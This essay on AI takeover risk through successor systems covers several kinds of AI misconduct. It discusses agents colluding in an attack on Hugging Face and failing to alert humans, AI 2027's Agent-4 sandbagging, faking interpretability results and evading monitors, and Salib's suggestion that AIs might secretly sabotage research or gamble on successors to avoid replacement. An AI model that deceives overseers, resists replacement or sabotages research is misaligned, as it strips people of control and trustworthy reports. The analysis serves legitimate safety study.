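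Sixty-eight days passed between the first message and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it, so the fault was probably growing while the company overlooked it. OpenAI could survive the delay because the agents were trying to fool a scorer. Agents trying to stay hidden from staff could have used the time to make themselves much harder to remove.

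Gradual change is also safer if AI systems fail independently, because the sound ones can then contain the faulty ones. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack. If each had decided independently, with say a 5% chance of joining, about 27 would have attacked instead of nearly 500. These agents were already using a forbidden channel, so they don't represent all the agents. Even so, copies of one model facing the same problem tended to reach the same conclusion.

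The agents also persuaded one another. One stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's system. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. AI systems can't keep each other in check if the well-behaved ones only refuse to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This addresses agents persuading each other, but not their failure to alert humans.

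### Millidge's proposal to stop only the foom

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, suggests focusing on preventing a foom, which he considers much easier than aligning whatever comes out of one. Developers train a system on measurable substitutes for what they want, and these become less reliable the further the system gets from its training conditions. A limit on the system's ability also limits how far it can get from those conditions and how well it can escape a test environment or mislead the tools researchers use to study it. After a foom, nobody would know where these limits were.

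Millidge also argues that aligning a system after a foom requires developers to build something very precise, while preventing a foom only requires them to break a feedback loop. They can start work on prevention with systems that have not yet improved themselves. During training, he would penalise a system for trying to modify itself or even thinking about it, altering the hardware it runs on, accumulating resources, or having a very large effect on the world.

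Millidge expects the penalties on self-modification and hardware changes to barely reduce systems' usefulness, because most useful tasks require neither. The penalty on resources and impact would make systems less useful, so he would relax it gradually as confidence in their alignment grew. He thinks developers should easily agree on this approach, since almost nobody would benefit from a foom without a way to align the resulting system.

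Since then, however, improving AI has become one of the things companies most want from their AI systems. A developer may lose little if its model refuses to work on its own code, but it would lose a large advantage if the model refused to help design its successor. The penalty on thoughts has another weakness, because training a system not to show certain thoughts may teach it to hide them. Researchers would then lose one of their best ways to detect a problem.

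A foom may also be unlikely. Millidge points out that performance follows a power law in computing power, with strongly diminishing returns. If a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), for example, where C is the computing power used in training, ten times the computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. More hardware alone would not cause a foom on such a curve. But a foom depends on the returns from redesigning the system, and he notes that these may follow a different law.

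A ban on self-modification would not have changed the Hugging Face attack, because no agent needed to modify its own model. A penalty on gathering resources might have helped, but it is the part of the proposal with significant drawbacks, and it addresses the misuse of existing abilities rather than rapid self-improvement ("foom").

The earlier sum gives a rough idea of how much danger would remain if a limit prevented any dangerous stronger system from ever appearing, which would make b·m zero. With the same invented numbers, the total risk would fall from 0.26 to 0.02 with people in charge, but only from 0.19 to 0.10 with the more trustworthy AI systems in charge, because they could still seize power with the abilities they already had. A real limit would reduce the risk by less in both cases, since it would stop an explosion but not gradual improvement through ordinary research.

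To reduce d as well, developers would have to set the limit below T, the ability needed for a takeover. Millidge would allow a high level of ability as long as it was bounded, and that level may be well above T. T would also fall as AI systems did more of the world's work, so a limit that was low enough at first could become too high even if no system got smarter.

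## AI systems that decline to build more capable ones: the arguments of Gans and Salib

Millidge wanted developers to prevent AI systems from improving themselves. Some writers think the systems may refrain without being made to, because a more capable system would threaten them for the same reasons it threatens people. If so, AI systems in charge would rarely build anything stronger than themselves. Takeover risk by proxy would then be small, and b in the earlier sum would stay low without any pause or treaty.

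The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that if aligning a very intelligent system is hard, people who build one will probably give it goals they did not intend. The system then faces the problem that delays Sable, since a more intelligent version of it might not share those goals. If it cannot solve this problem, it is better off staying as it is. The exception, according to the post, is a misaligned system that can solve alignment.

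### Gans's model of a paperclip factory

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans puts a version of this argument into mathematical form. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up using all the world's resources to do so. Gans places this AI in a "jungle economy", where nobody respects property. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. The stronger person loses nothing by taking things, and people cannot form alliances. An AI that is stronger than everyone and always wants more will end up with everything.

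A new AI starts with a strength of 0, however, and has to spend resources to become stronger. Let c(y) be the cost of reaching strength y, and f(s) the resources held by people of strength s. After paying for its strength and taking what all the weaker people have, the AI is left with

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI gains from becoming stronger as long as the next people it could rob have more resources than it would use to overpower them (f(y) > c′(y)). If this holds all the way up to the strongest person, the AI takes everything. It also has to use what it took from weaker people to overpower stronger ones.

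Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly, so f(s) is always 100, and c(y) = 40y². The marginal cost of strength is then 80y, which stays below 100 even at y = 1. The AI therefore chooses y = 1, takes all 100 units, spends 40 on strength and is left with 60. If c(y) doubles to 80y², the marginal cost is 160y and reaches 100 at y = 0.625. The AI stops there, takes 62.5 units, spends 31.25 and is left with 31.25, while the strongest 37.5% of people keep what they have.

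Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, much as a firm hires specialists, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI therefore has to switch on an "offspring" whose goal is power and hope to receive what the offspring gains, instead of spending 40 units to get a strength of 1 itself.

In Gans's model, the paperclip AI never receives the resources its offspring would acquire, because the offspring has different interests, wants more resources than the paperclip AI can spare, and becomes stronger than it. Gans defines a control problem by these three conditions, which apply equally to a person who switches on a dangerous AI. Suppose the paperclip AI has 5 units of resources and people have another 100. The paperclip AI can turn its 5 units into paperclips if it leaves the offspring switched off,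 but loses them if it switches the offspring on. It therefore leaves the offspring off, and people keep their 100 units.

The paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI, such as one that works out how to make paperclips from wood. A research AI does not accumulate power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI would not switch on a power-seeking AI either, because it would then lose its own resources. AI systems in this scenario become better at their work but get their resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that a paperclip AI cannot make people worse off.

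The result depends on the offspring being certain to keep everything. Let p be the chance that it is faithful and hands over the 60 units. The paperclip AI then expects 65p units if it switches the offspring on and 5 if it does not. If it values every paperclip equally, it will take the risk once p is above 1/13, or about 8%. An AI that already had 60 units would need p to be above one half, because it would be risking 60 units to get 120. AI systems in charge of a country would have a lot to lose, so they should be more careful than a system with almost nothing.

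But Gans's AI is harmless to people partly because it is weak. People who put AI systems in charge of ministries and armies would give them the strength that the paperclip AI declined to build, and those systems would not need an offspring to take the 100 units. Gans notes that a strong AI would also hesitate to switch on a power-seeking one if the offspring would find it worthwhile to overpower everyone. That is a reason to expect a low b, but it has no bearing on d, the chance that those in charge seize power themselves.

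In the model's jungle economy, people could take the 5 units from an AI with a strength of 0, so something like property law must protect the AI. Gans suggests that AI systems might accept property rights because they gain more from the protection than they would from violating those rights, but his model does not explain why stronger people would respect them.

Gans considers two ways his result could fail. First, the AI might give its offspring a better contract than people can write, such as an instruction to gather resources, hand them over and stop. He doubts this would work, because the offspring could never be sure that it had gathered enough or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep accumulating power rather than switch itself off. He worries more about the second possibility, that an AI might become more powerful without creating a separate offspring and commit its later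 self to its original goal. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this, but if it could, the paperclip disaster could still happen.

### Why an improved self may still be a threat

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks Gans assumes too much by requiring a specialised offspring and ruling out that an AI could solve alignment. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues without these assumptions that an AI has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself, that it will probably recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and that AI systems could work together to prevent such improvement. He uses "fear" to mean that a system able to plan towards its goals will act as if it feared anything that would stop it from achieving them.

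For the first claim, he imagines a paperclip-making system, AI1, that builds a more capable AI2. AI1 can give AI2 a copy of its own objective function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. If the rule counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, AI1 has created a competitor. To avoid this, AI1 could tie both systems to a single shared score, or retrain itself and so become AI2. If it retrained itself, AI1 would seem to have nothing to fear, since the improved system would still be AI1.

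Salib answers that it doesn't matter whether AI2 counts as the same individual. AI1 has to decide using the goals it has now, and it should refuse to become something that would not pursue them. People reason the same way. A parent might well refuse a drug that would make them cleverer but indifferent to their children, even though the person who woke up the next day would still be them.

Sharing a score doesn't solve this problem, because a system may learn to pursue something other than what the score measures. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every available key before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys at least as much as chests. Natural selection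 had a similar result in people, who care far more about food and sex than about how many descendants they have.

AI1 may likewise have learned to care about bending metal because doing so earned it rewards. AI2, trained on the same objective function, may discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to care about casting. AI2 would make more paperclips, but AI1 would see it as a rival that wastes metal. AI1 can read its objective function and copy it exactly, but its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, so it would have to understand its own workings before it could pass them on.

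This is a good answer to the idea that an improved self must be safe, at least for systems that developers train as they do today. It doesn't show that the problem is as hard for AI systems as it is for people, because an AI may have better ways to investigate itself, and some improvements may not require new training.

### Whether an AI would recognise the danger in time

Salib's second claim is about the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved system. He goes through all six possible orders.

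| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it has all three abilities | Low |
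| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects the easier abilities to come first. To recognise the danger, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs to understand this and also be excellent at machine learning. Alignment seems harder still, since there are many more ways to build a capable system than one that is also aligned. Human abilities fit this ranking. Most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous machines, a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So Salib thinks the third order in the table is by far the most likely.

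He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability if AI systems have a say in it. Systems at that level would be clever enough to see the danger of building more capable ones but not to remove it, and people would have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

Salib also argues that the orders that look dangerous are less dangerous under the conditions that would make them likely. If an AI could easily solve alignment before it could improve itself, alignment would be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should solve alignment soon too. If alignment came even before an AI could recognise the danger, it would have to happen more or less by itself. Perhaps all sufficiently capable minds would converge on the same moral principles, which would be good if those principles matched human values. Even after this adjustment, Salib rates the danger of the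 first order in the table as moderate or high.

The argument about alignment being easy treats alignment as equally difficult for everyone. But an AI might find it easy to preserve its own goals while people still found it hard to give an AI the goals they want. An AI could then reach one of the dangerous orders even if people were not close to solving alignment.

An AI may also improve AI systems without thinking about the danger. The commenter faul_sname gave an example under KvmanThinking's (2025) post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on graphics processors. The agent will reorder operations and write tests to check that the output stays the same. It is very unlikely to consider whether someone will use the kernel to train a competitor. Salib acknowledges that people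 could improve AI with narrow tools that have no awareness of their situation. He sees this as a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement. The distinction hardly matters for takeover risk by proxy, because a successor is equally dangerous whether its builder planned it or completed many separate tasks that led to it.

Salib cites GPT-4's ability to explain the risk that one AI poses to another as evidence that recognising the danger is easy. But an AI system can explain a risk without acting on it. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing much of its research work, which shows that AI systems can give a company a great deal of help in building their successors. This does not refute Salib's prediction of a plateau, because those agents were not in charge and may not have reached the level he has in mind.

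### Systems that do not protect their goals

Gans and Salib both assume that an AI cares whether its successor shares its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly every intelligent system would care, because its goals are more likely to be achieved if later versions of it share them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only if the system anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current goals.

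*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the system's goals must not favour the change, and names common designs that fail one of the conditions. A "model-free" learner repeats what has earned rewards in the past without predicting possible futures, so it cannot judge them by its current goals. A system that uses Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that it will always act in the best way afterwards, so it does not account for the possibility that changing itself will make it act differently.

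A system may also lose its goals by mistake, even if it cares about them. According to *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), imperfect optimisation can make an agent's later versions misaligned, though incomplete knowledge alone does not, and the damage may grow exponentially as the agent keeps modifying itself.

Nobody knows how closely today's language models resemble agents with stable goals. In the discussion with KvmanThinking, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be so confident that a system able to improve itself would have the kind of goals it tries to preserve. Charlie Steiner replied to KvmanThinking that a long process of self-modification should end with systems that preserve their goals, but could begin with something fairly incoherent, like a language model or a human being. If so, the caution Salib describes might appear only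 after the most dangerous improvements had been made.

Competition makes this worse. faul_sname pointed out that if 99 out of 100 agents refuse to build a successor because it might not share their goals, the successor will come from the one agent that doesn't care or wrongly believes it has solved the problem. The caution of the least cautious AI system with enough computing power then matters more than the average. This objection is strongest where many independent systems can start a training run. It is much weaker if the systems in charge control access to large data centres and can deny it to the one agent willing to build a successor.

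### Safer ways to become more capable

An AI that does care about its goals may still find ways to improve without putting them at much risk. It could train a copy of itself, compare the copy's decisions with its own, and delete the copy if the results were bad. People cannot do this with their own minds. A commenter on Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argued that an AI also has the process that created it available as a program. That process has already produced one mind with goals the AI considers right, so small changes to the process should produce similar minds. The AI could begin with a simple change, such as choosing better training material for itself.

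An AI's ability to test copies of itself is a real advantage, but the most important copy to test is one that has become more capable than its tester. That copy might behave well only during the test, which is the same problem people have with AI systems. Small steps would help, because each copy would be only slightly more capable than the system checking it, although small errors could add up over many generations. An AI patient enough to work this way might improve slowly instead of stopping altogether.

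Some goals may also be easier to pass on than others. An AI that wants only paperclips could check a successor's plans by counting the paperclips they would produce. An AI that cares about human welfare, fairness and freedom would find it much harder to check that a successor had understood all of them. If simple goals are easier to preserve, the systems with the best goals would hesitate longest to build successors, while those with crude and dangerous goals went ahead. Salib would presumably reply that trained systems seldom have goals as simple as a paperclip count. A simple goal also helps only if the AI knows what its goal is, and Salib's metal-bending AI cannot find its simple goal among its own parameters.

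Running faster or making more copies requires no training. A commenter on *truepath's shortform*, replying to a forum user who asked why an AI would not worry about changing its own goals, suspected that expanding one's own capabilities is much easier to do safely than creating a new kind of mind. Salib regards faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk improvement. He adds that an AI might have to do conspicuous things to get it, such as build a chip factory, and that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. But an AI system in charge of an economy could order the factory openly, as part of its job.

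He is more worried about copies. If AI1 wants to maximise the amount of metal that AI1 itself bends, a copy will want the same for itself and become a rival. He thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. Large groups of copies may also behave in ways that no member wanted.

The Hugging Face attack supports the second worry better than the first. Copies of the same model cooperated more than they competed. An AI system that refused on principle to train anything more capable could therefore still gain a great deal of power by running more copies of itself. Because it would have built no new model, b would look low, but d could rise substantially.

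### Gambling and pressure from developers

An AI has reason to wait for alignment to be solved only if it expects to keep what it has in the meantime, and many systems may not. Developers usually replace a model within months, and David Manheim points out in his post that a model helping to build the next one is helping to build its own replacement. He takes this as a reason for the model to refuse, but it can also be a reason to gamble. If the paperclip AI with 5 units expects a 90% chance that people will soon switch it off and take them, it can expect only half a unit from waiting. If it could switch on an offspring first, it would do so even if the chance of a faithful one were barely 1%.

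Commenters on Manheim's post raised the same problem. Early AI systems might be treated so badly that they would rather take a chance on a successor than continue as they are. One commenter suggested that developers could store old models instead of discarding them, although this might be expensive. If current models believed a promise to preserve old ones, they could become more cautious.

Like companies, AI systems may also race because a rival's system may build a successor even if they decline to. One commenter added that training pushes systems towards beliefs that make them productive, such as the belief that their alignment methods are probably good enough. Another replied that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that more capable systems would see more clearly whether it is. Clearer thinking would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not give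 a system a reason to trust its rivals.

Developers may not give AI systems the choice to decline. Josh Snider agreed with KvmanThinking that an AI like Sable could probably take over before it could safely improve itself. But he thought this would not prevent disaster, because developers will have AI systems do the work of improvement as soon as they can. Manheim likewise expects that companies could punish refusals or keep trying until a system cooperates. A commenter on his post doubted that training away refusals would be so easy, because the system might learn to comply only in situations that resemble its training. It could then obey during tests and quietly do poor work on the real project.

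The timing of the handoff therefore matters a great deal, because while people make the decisions, they can try to remove an AI's reluctance to build a successor. That reluctance can reliably lower b only once AI systems decide what to train or are strong enough to refuse. In the interval Kokotajlo expects between the two handoffs, AI systems could take over but could not openly stop their makers from building something worse.

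### How AI systems might stop everyone else

Even if every AI feared more capable systems, competition could still lead them to build one, as it may lead people to. Salib's third claim is that AIs might coordinate better than people to avoid this. One way would be to inspect code, though he admits this may be hard. Another is that an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There would also be very few systems able to improve themselves at first, perhaps only one, whereas several dozen human laboratories can already advance the field.

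The few AI systems would then have to prevent people from building a stronger one. Salib suggests that they could corrupt research data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce false results that mislead researchers. They would have a second motive, because people would probably stop running them once a better system was available. He presents this as a way AI systems might save humanity from itself.

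Something like this has happened in tabletop exercises, in which people play out how a crisis over advanced AI might develop. One participant reported in the comments on Manheim's post that the AI systems in one game, all of them misaligned, basically refused to begin rapid self-improvement because they did not expect to control the resulting superintelligences. In another game, the American AI's refusal became a demand. It would not continue improving AI until people it trusted were in power, and it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. These games show that human players find the argument natural, but they are weak evidence about AI systems, which may not reason like the players.

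A secret campaign of sabotage would lower b but raise d. To work for long, it would have to reach every serious laboratory in the world and escape detection. AI systems that could do this permanently would control what people can build, and people could not take that control back. This would already be a takeover, even if the systems did nothing else with their power. An open refusal would be much better, because people could hear the reasons and dispute them, but it would be easier to overrule.

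### Aligned with its maker

The caution Salib describes lasts only until an AI solves successor alignment, the problem of making a more capable system share its goals. The AI would have strong reason to work on this problem, and after solving it could build more capable systems without fearing them. But those systems would keep whatever goals the AI had. If it cares about bending metal, its successor will too, and will be far better at obtaining metal.

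People might benefit if the AI shared its method, since a reliable way to pass on one set of goals might work for another. A misaligned AI would have good reason to keep the method to itself, because people could use it to replace the AI with a system that shared their goals. The AI would also be unlikely to correct its own goals along the way. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, argues that changing completely alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing may be about as hard as building a new human-aligned AI from scratch. An AI that could do this would probably also notice if people had tricked it into trying.

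The effect on m, the chance that the new system takes over once it exists, can be large. Suppose that AI systems in charge build a successor only when there is at least a 95% chance that it will share their goals. If those goals are good, m is at most 0.05, compared with the invented figure of 0.3 for people. If the goals are bad, a successor that shares them is as dangerous as one that doesn't, and m may be close to 1. With a 20% chance that the goals are bad, m averages about 0.24, and with a 5% chance about 0.10. Even a perfect method of aligning successors would only reduce these averages to 0.20 and 0.05, because it would also pass on bad goals.

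## One model builds the next: the AI 2027 scenario

Salib expects an AI system to put off building a more capable one until it can pass on its own goals. In *AI 2027*, the system Agent-4 learns to pass on its goals in about two months, while its developers still think they are in charge. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. They wrote the race ending first, and it seemed the most plausible to them. In that ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

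### Who builds and who checks each model

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. Each new model does a larger share of the work of building the next one.

| Model | Who builds it | Who checks it | What it ends up pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Staff, with help from Agent-1 | Staff | Mostly the intended goals, with some flattery |
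| Agent-3 | Staff and thousands of copies of Agent-2 | Staff and Agent-2 | Whatever looks good to OpenBrain |
| Agent-4 | Mainly copies of Agent-3 | Agent-3 and other copies of Agent-4 | AI research, knowledge and influence |
| Agent-5 | Agent-4 | Agents 2, 3 and 4 | A world that is safe for Agent-4 |
| Consensus-1 | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart | International monitors | A compromise between its two makers |

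Two breakthroughs in March 2027 produce Agent-3. One is "neuralese", which lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of text. Researchers could read earlier models' reasoning, but they have to ask Agent-3 to translate its own. The other is a training cycle in which copies of a model think about a problem for a long time, and a new version learns to reach the same answers quickly. OpenBrain soon has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times.

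The safety team has a plan with three steps: align Agent-3, verify that it is aligned, and use it to align the next model. The first step partly succeeds. Agent-3 tries to produce work that looks good rather than work that is good, but it isn't plotting against anyone. The second step is inconclusive because an aligned model and a patient schemer would both behave as Agent-3 does, but OpenBrain still uses Agent-3 to align the next model.

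Agent-3 is the clearest example in the story of takeover risk by proxy. It has no plan to seize power, and it tries to make Agent-4 follow the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models. It fails for much the same reasons the staff did before it. Nobody can reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety. In the earlier sum, a system like Agent-3 would have a d close to zero, but the total risk to people would still be high because m is high.

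Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, then goes through an enormous training programme that mostly rewards it for completing long, difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow area where someone can check the facts, it rewards claims that look honest whether or not they are. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down. It cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed and also run the company's cybersecurity.

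### How Agent-4 gets to design Agent-5

Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. Probes that look for particular kinds of thought inside the model also detect a great deal about deception and takeover. The human alignment researchers write a memo proposing to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable.

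But the evidence is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. After someone leaks the memo to the press, the government joins OpenBrain's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the Spec and retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. People have thus decided that a stronger system will be built, but Agent-4 decides what it will be like. This is the interval Kokotajlo expects between the two handoffs, when people still set b and AI systems increasingly set m.

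Agent-4 now has to solve successor alignment for itself, and it starts with as little understanding of AI goals as the humans had. But its 300,000 copies, running at 60 times human speed, do 1.5 million years of research in a month. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project, plus copies of Agent-3 whose judgement they can't trust. The AI Futures Project adds in a footnote that trusting Agent-3's research too much was part of what had gone wrong.

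Agent-4's goals are a complicated mix of habits and drives, and it doesn't know which of them it would keep on reflection. So it gives Agent-5 a single goal instead of trying to copy its own. Agent-5's goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. This lets Agent-4 work out the details of what it wants later.

This spares Agent-4 the problem of Salib's metal-bending AI, which could not find its own goals. But Agent-5 is the kind of power-seeking successor that Gans's paperclip AI would leave switched off. In the story, Agent-5 stays loyal to Agent-4, and so, in effect, does Consensus-1 after it. By 2035, the Earth looks the way Agent-4 would have wanted. The authors had to pick one outcome to tell a story, but the one they picked requires Agent-4 to be very lucky.

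Agent-4 does most of this research openly. Studying how to align Agent-5 with Agent-4 is very similar to studying how to align it with the Spec, so Agent-4 needs to hide only some parts. When the staff ask for explanations, Agent-4 makes the work sound more complicated than it is, because people who understood it could use it to align Agent-4. The company therefore has something close to a solution to the alignment problem on its own servers, but can't use it because the only system that understands it has different aims.

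### When it becomes too late

In November, Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to rewrite much of itself as readable, though very long, code, and the result is Agent-5. OpenBrain assigns the older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are far behind it and Agent-4 sides with it. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. It supplies a tool for reading a model's thoughts that gives correct results in every test, then falsely shows that the model's thoughts are harmless.

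In 2028, Agent-5 becomes indispensable to the government and the armed forces. It reaches a private understanding with the leading Chinese system, whose goals also differ from what its developers intended. In 2029, the two countries sign a treaty to replace both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The treaty is supposed to bind Consensus-1 to the interests of both peoples, but Consensus-1 serves the two AI systems that designed it. Most people think alignment has been solved. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons because it needs the land.

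In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo puts this point of no return around September 2027, when Agent-4 is designing Agent-5. Both dates are years before the attack. Agent-4's strategy is to appear obedient, so executives and politicians go on arguing and giving orders for months, and the AI systems carry the orders out.

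September is better understood as the month when people's safety starts to depend on finding out what Agent-4 is doing. It seems too early to be the point of "no return" if that means people could no longer have stopped the takeover. Two more votes in October would have been enough to stop it, and in the scenario's other ending the committee does stop. Even in December, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off.

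### Judging a successor through its maker

People in the story can't find out what Agent-5's goal is, because they depend on explanations from Agent-4, which built it, on monitors that are either outclassed or colluding, and on tools that Agent-5 made. They can still read all the code but can't understand it. The rest of the plot depends on their inability to check Agent-5's goal. If OpenBrain could check it independently, Agent-4 could still try to plant its own goal in Agent-5, but it would probably fail.

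OpenBrain can't easily get an independent monitor either. It could in principle use the methods behind Agent-5 to make a cheaper and smarter version of Agent-3. But Agent-3 doesn't understand those methods, and having Agent-4 or Agent-5 build the monitor would defeat its purpose.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described the same danger in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*. He said that AI systems that run most of a company's research could tamper with later training runs so that new models serve them instead of the company. So much would be happening so fast that staff might be wrong even about which code had run.

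The AI Futures Project concedes that much depends on neuralese. If the first systems to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment far more easily, and the scenario becomes more optimistic. At the time of writing, the project knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its frontier models. If reasoning stays readable, people could examine a successor's reasoning themselves, without relying on the model that built it to explain it. They would lose this advantage if training taught models to write harmless-looking thoughts, which the project also considers possible.

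### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain of successors can go wrong even if every link is fairly reliable. Suppose each generation has a 0.95 chance of passing on the intended goals, whatever happened in other generations, and nobody can repair a failure. The chance that the goals survive ten generations is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

In the story, this would mean that every maker is equally good at aligning its successor and that one failure is permanent. The second assumption fits well, because once Agent-4 has the wrong goals, everything it builds works for Agent-4.

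The chance is much better if each generation is more skilled at this than the last. If the error starts at 0.05 and halves every time, the result after ten generations is

(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)(1 − 0.0125)… ≈ 0.90

It barely falls after that, however long the chain gets. About half of the total risk is in the first link, so getting better at aligning successors helps people only if the early generations are aligned. The AI systems in the scenario do become much better at this, but only after they have the wrong goals, so the improvement protects those goals.

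The error could also grow, because each model is harder to check than the one before. Agent-3 struggles to check Agent-4 because it can't read Agent-4's neuralese. If the error doubles each generation instead of halving, the chance falls to 0.41 after four generations and 0.08 after five.

The third version lets outsiders find and repair failures. Let a be the chance that the current generation has the intended goals. A sound generation has a 0.05 chance of producing a faulty successor, and outsiders have a 0.20 chance per generation of putting a faulty line right. The next value of a is then 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a). It settles where failures and repairs balance:

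a = 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.80

This assumes that somebody outside the chain can recognise a failure, and that a faulty system lets them fix it. The chance that none of ten generations goes wrong is still 0.60, so the 80% isn't people's chance of avoiding disaster. If a generation does go wrong, people are safe only if they repair it before it does something irreversible. Suppose they get a single chance to repair each failure, as OpenBrain did with the committee's vote, and the failure becomes permanent if they miss it. Each generation then has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 chance of causing a permanent failure, and the chance of getting through ten without one is 0.96^10, or about 0.66.

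All these figures are calculated as if the links were independent, which is doubtful. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, so it inherits any flaws Agent-3 already had. Agent-3 also fails at alignment for the same reasons as the staff. If generations share training methods and blind spots, they will tend to succeed or fail together.

That could make a long chain safer than it looks. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the shared method works for every generation and a 5% chance that it works for none. Each link then has a 95% chance of holding, and so does the whole chain of ten. If the links were independent, the chain would have only about a 60% chance.

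But shared blind spots also make repair less likely, because a monitor with the same blind spot as the system it watches will miss the failure it is meant to find. If the chance of repair drops from 0.20 to 0.02, the share of aligned generations eventually settles at about 0.29 instead of 0.80. An independent monitor may therefore help more than another small improvement in the training method.

The calculations also assume that each generation is either aligned or not. In the scenario, the models' goals worsen gradually, from Agent-2's flattery to Agent-3's concern with appearances to Agent-4's hostility. Each step might pass a test that only checked whether the new model was much worse than the old one. Experiments with AI systems that train other systems may eventually replace the invented error rates, but they would also have to measure this gradual change.

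### Rival models

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. They also found that the top American companies were only zero to two months apart, instead of the scenario's three to nine. The smaller gap is a problem for the plot, because OpenBrain's rivals would have models nearly as good as Agent-4, and those models could check it.

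Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) rewrites the story with two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Once the memo about Agent-4 has leaked, the president orders Agent-4 and a rival's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Each model gets the other's memories and records, and they run hundreds of tests in a week, including some that no human team could have designed.

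Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own records, and it points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's records. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down, a much better decision than the one in the race ending.

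It comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. That copy cooperates with the leading Chinese model and later spreads to computers around the world. The rival model gives people a second opinion, but only within the country that ordered the test.

More rivals also mean more systems that can go wrong. If three companies each have a chain with a 0.60 chance of staying aligned, and the chains are independent, there is a 0.94 chance that at least one stays aligned and a 0.78 chance that at least one doesn't. Whether this is better than a single chain depends on whether an aligned system can stop a misaligned one, or at least persuade people to stop it.

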